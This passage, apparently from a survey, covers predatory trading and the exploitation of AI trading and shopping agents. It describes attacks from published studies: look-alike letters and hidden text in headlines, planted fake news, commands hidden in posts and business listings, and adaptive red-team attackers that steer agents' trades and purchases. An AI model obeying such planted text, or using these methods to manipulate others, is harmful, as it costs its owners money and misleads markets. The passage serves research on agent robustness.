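The other reason is that an announcement brings buyers and sellers together. Supplying liquidity takes capital and attention, so some traders do it only when they know a large order is coming. Investors who already planned to buy can also wait for the announced sale. With more buyers present, even sellers who announced nothing may get a better price, which is why Admati and Pfleiderer call the overall effect on other traders ambiguous.

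The benefit of announcing a trade depends on whether the market believes the trader is uninformed, and informed traders also want to appear uninformed. According to *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade*, Admati and Pfleiderer argue that announcing commits a trader to a slow, public sale, which is costly for anyone whose information will soon be out of date. An agent that trades on a fixed schedule is even more believable, because its owner chose the date before the latest news arrived.

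### Resiliency

In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, a sale lowers the price until somebody buys. In real markets, part of the fall usually fades as new orders arrive. *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades* (Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues, 2015) models how the speed of this recovery, called the market's resiliency, determines whether a foreseeable trade attracts harmful or helpful trading. In the model, θ is the share of a temporary price change that survives into the next period, ranging from 0 (complete recovery) to 1 (no recovery).

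The model has three periods: before, during and after a forced sale. Other traders who foresee the sale can buy or sell in any period but must end with the position they started with. The table gives the price per unit that the forced seller receives for 20 units. It assumes that the starting price is 100, that each unit traded temporarily moves the price by 0.05, and that the sale carries no information about the asset's value.

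| | Nobody foresees the sale | One trader foresees it | Many traders foresee it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full recovery (θ = 0)** | 99.00 | 99.33 | 99.67 |
| **No recovery (θ = 1)** | 99.00 | 98.67 | 99.00 |

Traders who foresee the sale always sell ahead of it. If the market recovers fully, their early selling no longer affects the price when the forced seller arrives, and they then buy. In effect, they spread one large sale over three periods. If the market does not recover, their early selling is still lowering the price when the forced seller arrives.

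A single trader who foresees the sale helps the seller if θ is below about 0.76 and harms the seller if θ is higher. If many such traders compete, the seller gains at every θ below 1. The single-trader result is less favourable to the seller if the market suspects that the sale carries information, because price changes caused by information do not fade. Once a trade's permanent effect on the price is more than about 2.7 times its temporary effect, a single trader who foresees the sale harms the seller at any positive θ.

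The time between the early trade and the predictable one also matters, because the early trade's effect on the price fades. If 98 per cent of a price change survives each second, nearly all of it is left after two seconds but only about 30 per cent after a minute. An adversary who knows only the day of a trade may therefore do no harm. It can do a lot if it knows the exact second, and in a sandwich attack the price has no time to recover between the two trades.

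### An oil fund that published its trading dates

Bessembinder and colleagues tested their model on the United States Oil Fund, then by far the largest exchange-traded fund tracking crude oil. Instead of oil itself, the fund held futures contracts, which are agreements to buy oil at a later date. Every month it had to "roll" its holdings by selling the contracts about to expire and buying the next ones. It published the dates of these trades on its website, and anyone could estimate their size from its reported assets. One trader told the *Wall Street Journal* that profiting from them was very easy.

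The study covers the 12 rolls from March 2008 to February 2009, when the fund's sales grew from 1 to 16 per cent of the day's trading in the expiring contract. The fund wanted to match the official closing price, but its roll was often larger than the whole market's trading in the two minutes that set that price. The study compares roll days with days shortly before, using the order book and a regulator's records of which account made each trade.

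Trading conditions were slightly better on roll days. The average gap between the best buying and selling prices narrowed from 1.17 to 1.13 basis points (hundredths of 1 per cent) in the expiring contract, and from 1.51 to 1.40 in the next one. The number of accounts supplying liquidity rose from 9,698 to 10,470 in the expiring contract and from 860 to 1,416 in the next. In the expiring contract, only about 1 per cent of a temporary price change remained after a minute. In the next contract, 69 per cent remained after one minute and 33 per cent after three, so a lone predator could have done damage there by trading within minutes of the fund.

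To look for predators, Bessembinder and colleagues sorted accounts by whether they traded with or against the fund before, during and after the roll. It became significantly more common for accounts to trade in the fund's direction before the roll and against it on the day and afterwards. These accounts traded ahead of the fund, but they also took the other side of its trades when it needed counterparties. The researchers found no increase in accounts trading in the same direction as the fund on the roll day. However, they counted each account's net trades for the day, so they could have missed someone who sold in the morning and bought back at the close.

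The fund still paid a substantial amount to roll its contracts. Using prices from 2006 to 2013, Bessembinder and colleagues estimate that the contract the fund was buying became about 25 basis points more expensive, relative to the one it was selling, before and during each roll. Over 12 rolls, that is about 3 per cent a year, or nearly $120 million on the $3.9 billion the fund held in February 2009. Much of the change came before the fund began to trade, which is consistent with others trading ahead of it, and all of it had reversed by the time the contract expired. Bessembinder and colleagues consider the cost moderate for a fund that replaces its entire portfolio every month, though they could not observe what the same trades would have cost if the fund had made them in secret.

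### Announced and unannounced orders side by side

*Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* comes closer to that comparison, using Hyperliquid's public scheduled orders. Its data from July 2025 to March 2026 cover 465,000 of these automated orders and 4.3 million large orders that traders split up without announcing. During execution, announced orders moved the price about 10 basis points less than comparable unannounced ones. The study found little or no front-running. In the second or two between the announcement and the first trade, the price moved against the order by about 0.1 basis points on average.

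Traders chose whether to announce their orders, so those with valuable information may have kept quiet. The study partly addresses this by comparing announced and unannounced orders from the same trader, and the announced ones still moved the price less. Most of the announced orders were also too small to be worth attacking. The median announced order was about $9,100 and made up 0.45 per cent of the market's trading while it ran.

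### When predictability hurts

The models and data suggest that a foreseeable trade is most dangerous when few others can foresee it, when the market is thin or slow to recover, and when the trader cannot cancel. An agent whose habits only one adversary has worked out may therefore be worse off than a fund that announces its plans, because nobody competes with that adversary for the profit. Being able to cancel helps because anyone who sells ahead of an order that never arrives has to buy back without the expected fall in price. On Hyperliquid, traders cancelled 34 per cent of the announced orders before they finished.

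Competition may not be enough if the forced order grows as the price moves. *Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (Zhao, 2026) studies sixteen Korean funds, launched in May 2026, that follow the shares of Samsung Electronics or the chipmaker SK Hynix. Most funds of this type promise double the share's return each day. Such a fund might hold shares worth 200, bought with 100 from investors and 100 of borrowed money. If the shares fall by 10 per cent, they are worth 180 and the investors' stake is worth 80. To start the next day at double exposure, the fund can hold only 160 of shares, so it must sell 20 around the close. If the shares rise, it must buy more.

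Speculators who sell early after bad news push the price down further, which forces the fund to sell more. In Zhao's model this happens even with a very large number of speculators, none of whom can move the price alone. The size of the effect depends on the "loop gain", the extra price change caused by the fund's own order for each unit of change in the closing price. At a loop gain of 0.5, a fall of 1 per cent would become 2 per cent if nobody traded against it. Zhao estimates the loop gain at 0.03 to 0.10 for all but one of the American shares studied, and at 0.51 on average for SK Hynix after the launch, when the trades that all such funds worldwide had to make averaged 22.4 per cent of the share's daily trading.

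If speculators were pushing the closing price too far, it should bounce back the next day. Zhao examined how the two Korean shares reacted to overnight news from the American market and found that, on average, 75 per cent of the first day's reaction had reversed by the next close. The same shares showed no such reversal before the launch, and neither did other Korean shares or American ones with leveraged funds. Zhao estimates that the feedback raised SK Hynix's annualised volatility from 100 to 136.7 per cent over nine weeks and cost investors in its funds 17.6 per cent of their investment. Both estimates come from a model fitted to market prices, not from traders' accounts.

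Korean regulators asked the funds to spread their trades over the day. In Zhao's simulations, spreading the trades increases volatility, because speculators can infer most of the funds' order for the day from overnight news and take positions when the market opens, whatever time the funds trade.

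## Experiments with language-model trading agents

Anyone can calculate a leveraged fund's next order. A language-model agent's orders are harder to predict because they depend on the prices, news and posts it reads and on how the model interprets them. Most experiments from 2025 and 2026 therefore test how agents respond to false inputs rather than whether their orders can be predicted. Researchers replay old prices, give the agent false information, and measure how many of its decisions change and how much money it loses. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) also let the attacker trade.

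### Earlier work: training an opponent against a frozen agent

Before anyone built trading agents on language models, researchers were training opponents against frozen programs, which no longer learn. They call such an opponent an adversarial policy. It learns how one particular program responds, and may do badly against any other. Timbers and colleagues trained opponents this way in toy poker. In 2019 Adam Gleave and colleagues did so with simulated robots, in a game where a runner has to get past a blocker. Their blocker never stood up, yet it beat the frozen runner in 86 per cent of games, against 47 per cent for an ordinary blocker. Another team later trained an opponent that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than the best human players, although the opponent did not play Go well by ordinary standards.

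Early studies attacked trading programs through the data the programs read. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) describes an attack that adds a small distortion, computed from known market data, to a high-frequency price stream. The same distortion could fool three different price-prediction models, even in tests where the attacker could not see inside them.

*Adversarial trading* (2021) put an adversary into a simulated market with 40 investors and a market maker that adjusted its quotes to the balance of orders. The adversary reduced the market maker's earnings but lost about 50,000 on average, while the investors' average loss fell from 4,000 to 2,000. This strategy might suit a rival who only wants to drive the market maker out, but it would not suit a trader seeking profit.

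### Flat scores under manipulated prices

*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models trading cryptocurrency on four versions of historical prices: unaltered, with random noise, with false breakouts and altered trends, and with false signals aimed at common trading rules. Nobody traded against the models. To create such distortions in practice, an attacker would have to tamper with the agent's price feed or spend enough to move the real market. The score, from 0 to 100, combines total return, return relative to volatility, the share of winning trades and the largest fall in value.

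| Model | Unaltered | Random noise | False breakouts | False signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 46.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 47.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Seven others | 32.7–33.3 | 32.0–33.9 | 33.0–33.5 | 32.1–34.3 |

The seven models in the last row each moved by less than two points. They include Grok 4.1 Fast, which came second overall on the benchmark. Yuan and colleagues infer that these models follow a fixed strategy, probably trading very little or buying and holding, and that they withstand manipulation only because they are "inert".

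An agent with a flat score may resist false signals and still be easy to predict. Suppose one agent buys a coin every Monday at noon, whatever the market does, and another buys whenever the price rises above its 20-day high. A false breakout fools the second agent but not the first. But anyone who has noticed the Monday purchases can buy at 11:59 each week and sell to the agent a minute later. An agent that bought once and never trades again would also have a flat score and be even more predictable, but it gives an opponent no order to trade ahead of. TraderBench cannot distinguish the Monday buyer from the permanent holder because it has no opponent who could profit by trading ahead of the Monday buyer. A flat score also doesn't prove that an agent's trades stayed the same, since different trades can earn the same score.

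The models that did respond are also hard to rank. Yuan and colleagues call Gemma3-27B the most exploitable, but its 28-point drop was a response to random noise. Signals designed to mislead lowered its score by only 7.5 points, and GPT-4o scored higher with them than without. Each model had a single run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Running an agent repeatedly on the same input measures its regularity more directly. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), a survey, describes a study that ran financial agents more than 4,700 times on identical inputs. Agents built on frontier models repeated their decision in 50 to 96 per cent of cases. Agents built on small models, of 7 to 20 billion parameters, almost always repeated theirs but gave the right answer only 20 to 42 per cent of the time. An owner who picks a small model to save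 money may therefore get an agent that is worse at its job and easier to predict. In a live market, however, an adversary would find agents harder to predict than these figures suggest, because an outsider rarely knows exactly what an agent has read.

### False headlines

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, tested a trading system in which the language model only matches each headline to a company and scores the headline as good or bad news. The system then combines that score with a price forecast from a separate model. The attacker has no access to the system but knows that it reads headlines, knows at least one stock it trades, and can change the text of a headline, as a rogue editor could.

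They tried two changes that a human reader would not see:

- **Look-alike letters.** The attacker replaces a letter in the company's name with an identical-looking one from another alphabet. FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text, misread 99 per cent of these headlines. The system fails to connect the headline with the company and may miss a good trade.
- **Hidden text.** The attacker adds a sentence about heavy losses that web browsers do not display but the model reads. FinBERT misread 67 per cent of these.

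The attacker altered headlines on only one day in a 14-month simulation. Ren and colleagues found that this reduced the annual return by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.7 points in the worst case. The system stayed profitable throughout, so its owner might never have noticed. The attack also worked on other models, including FinGPT and OpenAI's o3. It is a case of steering because it relies on a predictable response, but the attacker takes no position in the stock. The study measures the owner's loss but does not establish whether anyone could profit from causing it.

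Plainly visible lies can also mislead trading agents. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), which covers more than 10,000 decisions on 15 stocks, invented news succeeded 62 per cent of the time on average, compared with 14 per cent for attacks on the agent's controlling instructions. The invented stories worked because they shared marks of credibility with real news, so a filter that looks only at the text cannot distinguish them.

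Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, found a smaller effect and no such gap. They tested a team of GPT-4.1 agents trading Bitcoin and four technology stocks in the first quarter of 2026. Replacing a tenth of the news with invented articles changed about a fifth of the decisions that were not already what the attacker wanted. Instructions hidden in social media posts changed 24 to 30 per cent, but the difference between the two attacks could be due to chance. The size of the effect evidently depends a lot on the agent and on what else it reads.

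Ordinary news may influence these agents less than the attack results suggest. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), agents that could read the headlines sold 31.4 per cent of the stocks they held that had bad news. Agents that could not read them sold 31.2 per cent of such stocks, because they were reacting to the prices. This is compatible with the attack results, since real bad news has usually moved the price by the time an agent reads about it and an invented story has not. But if agents mostly react to prices, an adversary may be able to anticipate many of their trades from public data, without planting false stories.

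### An attack that learns from the agent's reactions

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that adapts to a trading agent's decisions. The agent stores news and past decisions in a layered memory and chooses each day whether to buy, sell or hold. Every day the attacker makes small edits to real Bitcoin news, such as changing a figure, reversing a trend or swapping one cause for another. It then checks which kinds of edit changed the agent's decision and uses those more often. The test covers 60 days in March and April 2023.

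| Attack | Decisions changed | Agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.50% |
| AutoRedTrader | 26.67% | 22.27% |
| AutoRedTrader without feedback | 21.67% | 40.13% |
| AutoRedTrader without restyling | 18.33% | 21.64% |
| AutoRedTeamer | 21.67% | 44.18% |
| Pliny | 16.67% | 52.73% |
| LIFE | 15.00% | 39.86% |

The last three rows are general-purpose methods that Liu and colleagues adapted for comparison. All three raised the agent's return, and one more than doubled it. The full attack changed 16 of the 60 decisions and lowered the agent's return by just over one percentage point, while a version that didn't restyle the edited news changed only 11 and lowered the return slightly more. Over 60 days of trading a single asset, whether a changed decision helps or hurts depends largely on what the price does next. An attacker who wants to profit therefore has to control the direction of the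 agent's trade, not just disturb it.

The feedback is the part that bears on predictability, because the attacker uses it to learn a regularity in one particular agent's behavior. The feedback accounts for three extra changed decisions out of 60. Unlike an outsider, the attacker sees the agent's return, knows what the agent would have done without the false news, and can alter the instructions that frame the agent's reasoning.

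### False posts inside a team of agents

Many trading systems divide the work among several language-model agents. Some act as analysts, who each read one kind of source and pass their views to a coordinator that makes the trading decision. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026), Sua, Dong and colleagues examined whether this structure spreads a false signal or absorbs it. Their agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and traded Apple shares in November 2021. The attacker could only add social media posts and followed a script that did not adjust to the agents. The researchers assumed that the posts reached the social media analyst, and varied them from 15 to 75 per cent of what it read.

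Consistently negative posts reduced the monthly return of a single agent, which read everything itself, by 5.2 to 6.2 percentage points. With three analysts and one coordinator, the reduction grew from 0.6 points at the lowest dose of negative posts to 4.4 at the highest. With a second coordinator, it was at most 2.4 points, and at most 1.3 when one coordinator had to look for reasons to buy and the other for reasons to sell. When posts were randomly positive or negative, the return rose by one or two points.

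In the same test on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the team with one coordinator lost 6.1 points at the highest dose, more than the single agent's 4.7, so division of labour alone does not protect an agent. The designs with several coordinators did better than both. All these figures come from one stock in one month, and Sua and colleagues point out that in a long falling market a negative campaign might happen to agree with the facts. The agent would then lose little by believing it.

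*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) also tests the effect of fake news, using about 100 large American stocks over one month. An agent that chose its own tools earned 7.81 per cent without news, 11.59 per cent with real news and 5.26 per cent with fake news. An agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps earned 5.83 per cent with fake news and spread its money far more widely. The other attacks in *TradeTrap* falsify the agent's tools, memory or account records. They can cause large losses, but they require access to the agent's components and would work whether or not the attacker knew its habits.

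In the replays of recorded prices, the agent's orders do not move the market. In practice, an opponent would try to profit from the price change that those orders cause. The experiments can show that a false story leads an agent to sell at the wrong time, but not how much an opponent would have earned by selling just before the agent did.

### A trader that learned what to post

Byrd's simulation includes such an opponent and uses the older method of training it against a fixed target, in this case a simple sentiment trader. About once a minute, the trader samples recent posts about a stock and labels each one positive, neutral or negative with RoBERTa, a small language model for classifying text. It buys if positive posts dominate and sells if negative ones do.

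The attacker is a reinforcement-learning trader, a program that starts without a strategy and adjusts its behaviour to increase a reward, in this case the growth of its portfolio. About every 30 seconds, it chooses how many shares to trade and how positive or negative its post about the stock should be. Llama 3.2, a language model from Meta, writes the post, which goes into the feed that the sentiment trader reads. The attacker has no information about the sentiment trader's rule and is not instructed to mislead anyone.

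Both traders send orders to a simulated exchange that also replays real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one fund over five days. The two traders can therefore move the price, but the replayed orders do not change in response. The table shows the average daily profit across the nine securities.

| | Learning trader | Sentiment trader |
|---|---|---|
| Each trading without the other | $518 | $11 |
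| Both trading, no posts from the learner | $533 | −$17 |
| Both trading, with posts from the learner | $803 | −$20 |

The middle row comes closest to a test of anticipation, because the learning trader can only watch the order book and trade. The sentiment trader went from a small profit to a small loss, while the learning trader gained about $15. Byrd takes this as a sign that the learning trader uses whatever information is in the order book. The learning trader may also have moved the price against the sentiment trader by placing large orders, without predicting anything.

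Posting raised the learning trader's profit by half, and profit rose for seven of the nine securities. Very little of the increase came from the sentiment trader, whose loss grew by only about $2 a day. The rest came from the recorded orders, presumably because the sentiment trader's purchases and sales moved the price in the learning trader's favor. An adversary can therefore use an agent to move prices even when the agent has little to lose, and an owner who watches only the agent's profit may see nothing wrong.

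The size of the gain in other settings is uncertain. Profits varied by well over $1,000 from run to run for most of the securities, with about 20 runs of each. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of $270 roughly one time in six. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than that because both set-ups used the same trading days. The profits also come from the same hour of trading on which the learner had trained. When it traded alone later in the day, its average profit fell to about $20. The target was easy to exploit because it followed a fixed rule and could not detect that the posts had stopped being informative. Byrd suggests replacing it with a trader that learns, to find out how much manipulation it takes before such a trader ignores the feed.

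### Many agents on one model

What an adversary learns by studying one agent usually applies to only one owner's trades. If many owners build on the same model, all their agents may share a predictable behavior, and the adversary can spread the effort of discovering it over many targets. The agents' combined order is also larger. A $10,000 purchase may not be worth trading ahead of in a deep market, but 400 such purchases in the same minute total $4 million.

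Even if owners have each agent decide at random, an opponent can predict roughly how many will sell and plan for it, without knowing what any single agent will do. If each of 400 agents independently has a 30 per cent chance of selling, about 120 will sell, and the number will fall between 102 and 138 about 95 per cent of the time. If all 400 react to the same trigger, the number that sell will be close to either 0 or 400. This is harder to forecast for an opponent who does not know the trigger, but one who knows it or can plant it can profit far more.

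In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) a position in a stock and one fake headline, and all three sold everything. The models also sold everything after reading the fake press release that cut $2.2 billion from the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes in 2000. In a simulated market with 400 agents that decide as these models do, the fake headline caused a crash in every run, because each agent sold its whole position in one order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. The trading pause that American exchanges use for large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs. Automatic halts and firm loss limits, placed outside the model so that they could act before it responded, prevented the crashes.

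In a version of the same simulation without an attacker, a crash the size of the one in May 2010 lowered the price by 9.2 per cent. With 400 agents whose model sells when prices fall, the drop was 17.3 per cent. A trader who knew how these agents react could start the selling and buy back at the bottom, as in the theory of predatory trading, but the simulation did not test this.

By September 2026, the brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by agents, according to Wang and Saxena. Those agents may use different models, prompts or news feeds. Only records from agents trading in live markets could show how often their orders coincide.

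Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how similarly different models behave. They gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value explains. What remained was a model's reaction to everything else, such as recent trends and analysts' opinions. If these reactions were independent, they would cancel out in a large group. The variance of the group's average is

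(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²,

where *N* is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's reaction and ρ is the average correlation between two agents. The first term vanishes as the group grows, but the second does not. With the measured correlations, the variance could fall only from 0.021 for one model to about 0.010, however many models the group contained.

More capable models were more alike, and whether two models came from the same company did not help predict how alike they were. If that holds generally, buying models from several suppliers would give less variety than it seems to. The evidence is limited because the 21 pairs all come from the same seven models, so they are not independent observations. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers per scenario before comparing models, which removes some of the randomness that would make individual agents' orders differ.

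Acting alike can also make prices more accurate. In a simulation by the same researchers, language-model agents traded alongside others that bought and sold at random, while the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language-model agents. When all the traders were agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the average error was about 1.33, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was about 2.10. The agents received a fairly accurate signal of the true value, and they all bought when the price was too low. Their purchases were predictable, but anyone who bought ahead of them would have helped to correct the price.

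The result reversed when every agent read the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the signal was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only language-model agents in the market, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent when the comments were neutral. The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment tests whether agents follow instructions as well as whether they believe false claims. Nobody in this market traded against the agents, so the experiment is another test of false inputs.

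Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether language models follow one another. Ren and colleagues report that in experiments at the Federal Reserve, language-model agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. Another study they cite found that models largely copy an analyst's rating in the text they are given, even a fake one. A third found that similar prompts led to correlated trading. Together, these results suggest that agents place similar orders mainly because they process the same text in the same way, and much less because they follow one another. That would favour an adversary who can get a story into a widely used news feed. It would also mean that two owners using the same model could make their agents harder to exploit together by giving them different sources and instructions.

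## Experiments with agents that shop, sell and negotiate

A seller can study a buying agent more easily than a trader can study a rival, because the seller writes much of what the agent reads. If the agent prefers listings in the top row, the seller gains by paying for a place there. If it takes the first acceptable offer, the seller gains by answering fastest, even without the lowest price. If it trusts a badge, a seller with that badge can charge more. Buyers can exploit a selling agent in a similar way. If it lowers its price on a schedule, say by $5 after every refusal, anyone who refuses often enough will get its lowest price.

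Agents also make random mistakes, which cost their owners money but are little use to a seller who can't predict them. Experimenters can separate these mistakes from biases by repeating a choice many times with the positions, prices and badges shuffled. Averaging the results cancels out the random mistakes and leaves the biases.

### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by language-model agents. A customer's agent might search for a restaurant with certain dishes and outdoor seating. It messages the businesses it finds, receives priced proposals and pays for one. The agent is instructed to meet every requirement at the lowest price.

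Every model strongly preferred the proposal that arrived first. Agents chose it 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first proposal in some conditions. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference, choosing the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent of the time when hiring contractors. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

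An opponent can use this bias because it always favors fast replies, and replying fast takes little effort. The experiment recorded which proposals won but did not have sellers raise their prices to find the limit, so it is unknown how much more the fastest seller could have charged. Neither side learned from earlier rounds, so the agents did not face an opponent that adapted to them.

When the list of search results grew from three businesses to a hundred, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early proposals. The small model Qwen3-14b instead stopped before it had paid or bought from several businesses without comparing them, mistakes that a seller could hardly plan to exploit.

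The researchers also let businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards, made-up customer numbers and warnings about food poisoning at competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o and two small open models paid the manipulative businesses more often. Commands hidden in the descriptions, a form of prompt injection, often redirected all of the weaker models' payments.

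### Rows, columns and badges

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) studied only how agents choose among the products in front of them. The agents saw a mock shopping page with eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one for a typical person. For each of eight product categories, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page with random product positions and badges and small random changes to prices, ratings and review counts.

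All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. A "Sponsored" label slightly lowered a product's chances of being chosen, while an "Overall Pick" badge from the platform raised them a great deal. For a product that Gemini would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time, the badge raised the rate to 42.6 per cent. The table shows how much a seller could raise the price after each improvement without losing sales.

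| Improvement | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row to top row | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating up by 0.1 | about 33% | 67% | about 25% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

The position bias persisted despite an instruction to ignore position. It also persisted when the agents received a plain ranked list of product data with no page or images, although Gemini then chose the third position most often.

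Allouah and colleagues tested for mistakes separately, using pages where one product was plainly the best. When the only difference was a price 1 per cent lower, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper product more than 63 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 still missed slightly cheaper products about 9 per cent of the time. Larger discounts mostly eliminated these mistakes. A seller can't predict a particular mistake, but if agents often miss small price differences, charging 1 per cent more than competitors carries little risk.

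The study also included a simple adaptive opponent, a second language model acting for one seller. It was given the page and each product's share of the agent's purchases, then rewrote that seller's description without inventing features. On average, the product's share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but a few had very large effects, including a 21.8-point gain for a mousepad. The seller had only one attempt, and the other sellers did not respond.

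Position mattered much less in the Microsoft market, where GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses listed in search results. Agents there could message the businesses before deciding, whereas on the shopping page they had to choose from what they saw. A seller who wants to exploit a model's bias therefore has to test it in the setting where the agent will shop.

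### What a better position is worth

Allouah and colleagues measured how much a product's position on the page affects its chance of selling. In their model, that chance is proportional to *e* raised to the sum of the product's weights. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row has a weight of 1.224 and the second column 0.557, while the bottom right corner has a weight of zero. The same product is therefore e^1.781, or about 5.9, times as likely to sell from the second column of the top row as from the bottom right corner. If eight products are equally attractive, the one in the better position gets 27 per cent of sales and the one in the worse position gets 4.5 per cent.

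Suppose that agents running on this model make 10,000 purchases a month in one category, and that the seller earns $4 on each sale. The seller would make 450 sales a month from the bottom right corner and 2,700 from the better place. The extra 2,250 sales are worth $9,000, so the seller would pay at most that much per month to move. Moving from an average place, which already gets an eighth of the sales, would be worth about $5,800.

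If several similar sellers bid for the place, most of this money goes to the platform. The platform may also have to label the listing as sponsored, which would reduce the listing's share to about 24 per cent and the value of moving it from the corner to about $7,900. The seller also needs to know which model is shopping, because with GPT-4.1, which prefers the top left corner, the same move would be worth only about $3,250.

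### Did newer models lose these biases?

Results from 2026 suggest that strong models are now less influenced by a listing's position but respond very consistently to its contents. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 language models 3,600 choices among real New York hotels, with each choice shown in two different orders. Five small open models picked the first-listed hotel 88 to 100 per cent of the time, so whoever orders the list can determine nearly all their bookings. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, chose mainly by price and quality, although some still favoured one position.

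Kireyev used each model's choices between two hotels to estimate how it weighed price, reviews and other features. Those estimates predicted its choice among five new options 42 to 52 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. More capable models chose more consistently, which makes them easier to predict, but their capability was unrelated to what they preferred. GPT-5.4 would pay $107 more per night for one extra point of review score, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, would pay $500 more. Some small models hardly reacted to price until it reached about $200, so a hotel that knew this could raise the price of a $150 room to $195 and lose few of their bookings.

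Reasoning may also reduce position bias. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that position affected agents' choices mainly when models were set to low reasoning effort. An owner who chooses this cheaper setting may therefore get an agent that is easier to steer.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the value of sales claims. They showed a model two matched products, added a one-sentence claim to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table gives the resulting price premium for headphones.

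| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine in ten buyers keep it (the other listing: one in ten returns it) | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

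The first three sentences give information about the product, so a careful shopper might reasonably pay more for one that is popular or recommended. The last row is a clearer case of bias, because both listings state the same fact. GPT-4o would pay 22.3 per cent more for the positive wording, while the wording did not affect Llama's choices.

Being listed first was worth at most 3.2 per cent of the price with highly price-sensitive models, but 14 per cent with GPT-4o mini and over 80 per cent with two small models. The low figure seems small beside the doubling that Allouah and colleagues found, probably because the two products in this test were otherwise equivalent, which made a price difference easy to notice. Position probably matters more when a page has many products that differ in several ways.

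The evidence on newer models has two large gaps. Buecheler and colleagues did most of their work on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The hotel test shows all the options at once, so a model that does well on it might still take the first proposal in a market where offers arrive one at a time.

### A shopkeeper that customers could talk round

In 2025 Anthropic had an agent built on its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through workplace chat. The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed testing it, and they soon learned that it gave way when asked. They talked it into discount codes, reductions in prices it had already quoted, and free goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff,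 the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The agent running the shop consistently gave in to requests, and customers adapted to this. It also made mistakes that nobody had provoked. It told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist, and it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Its habit of setting prices without checking costs falls between these two kinds of failure, because customers who noticed it could order more of whatever was underpriced.

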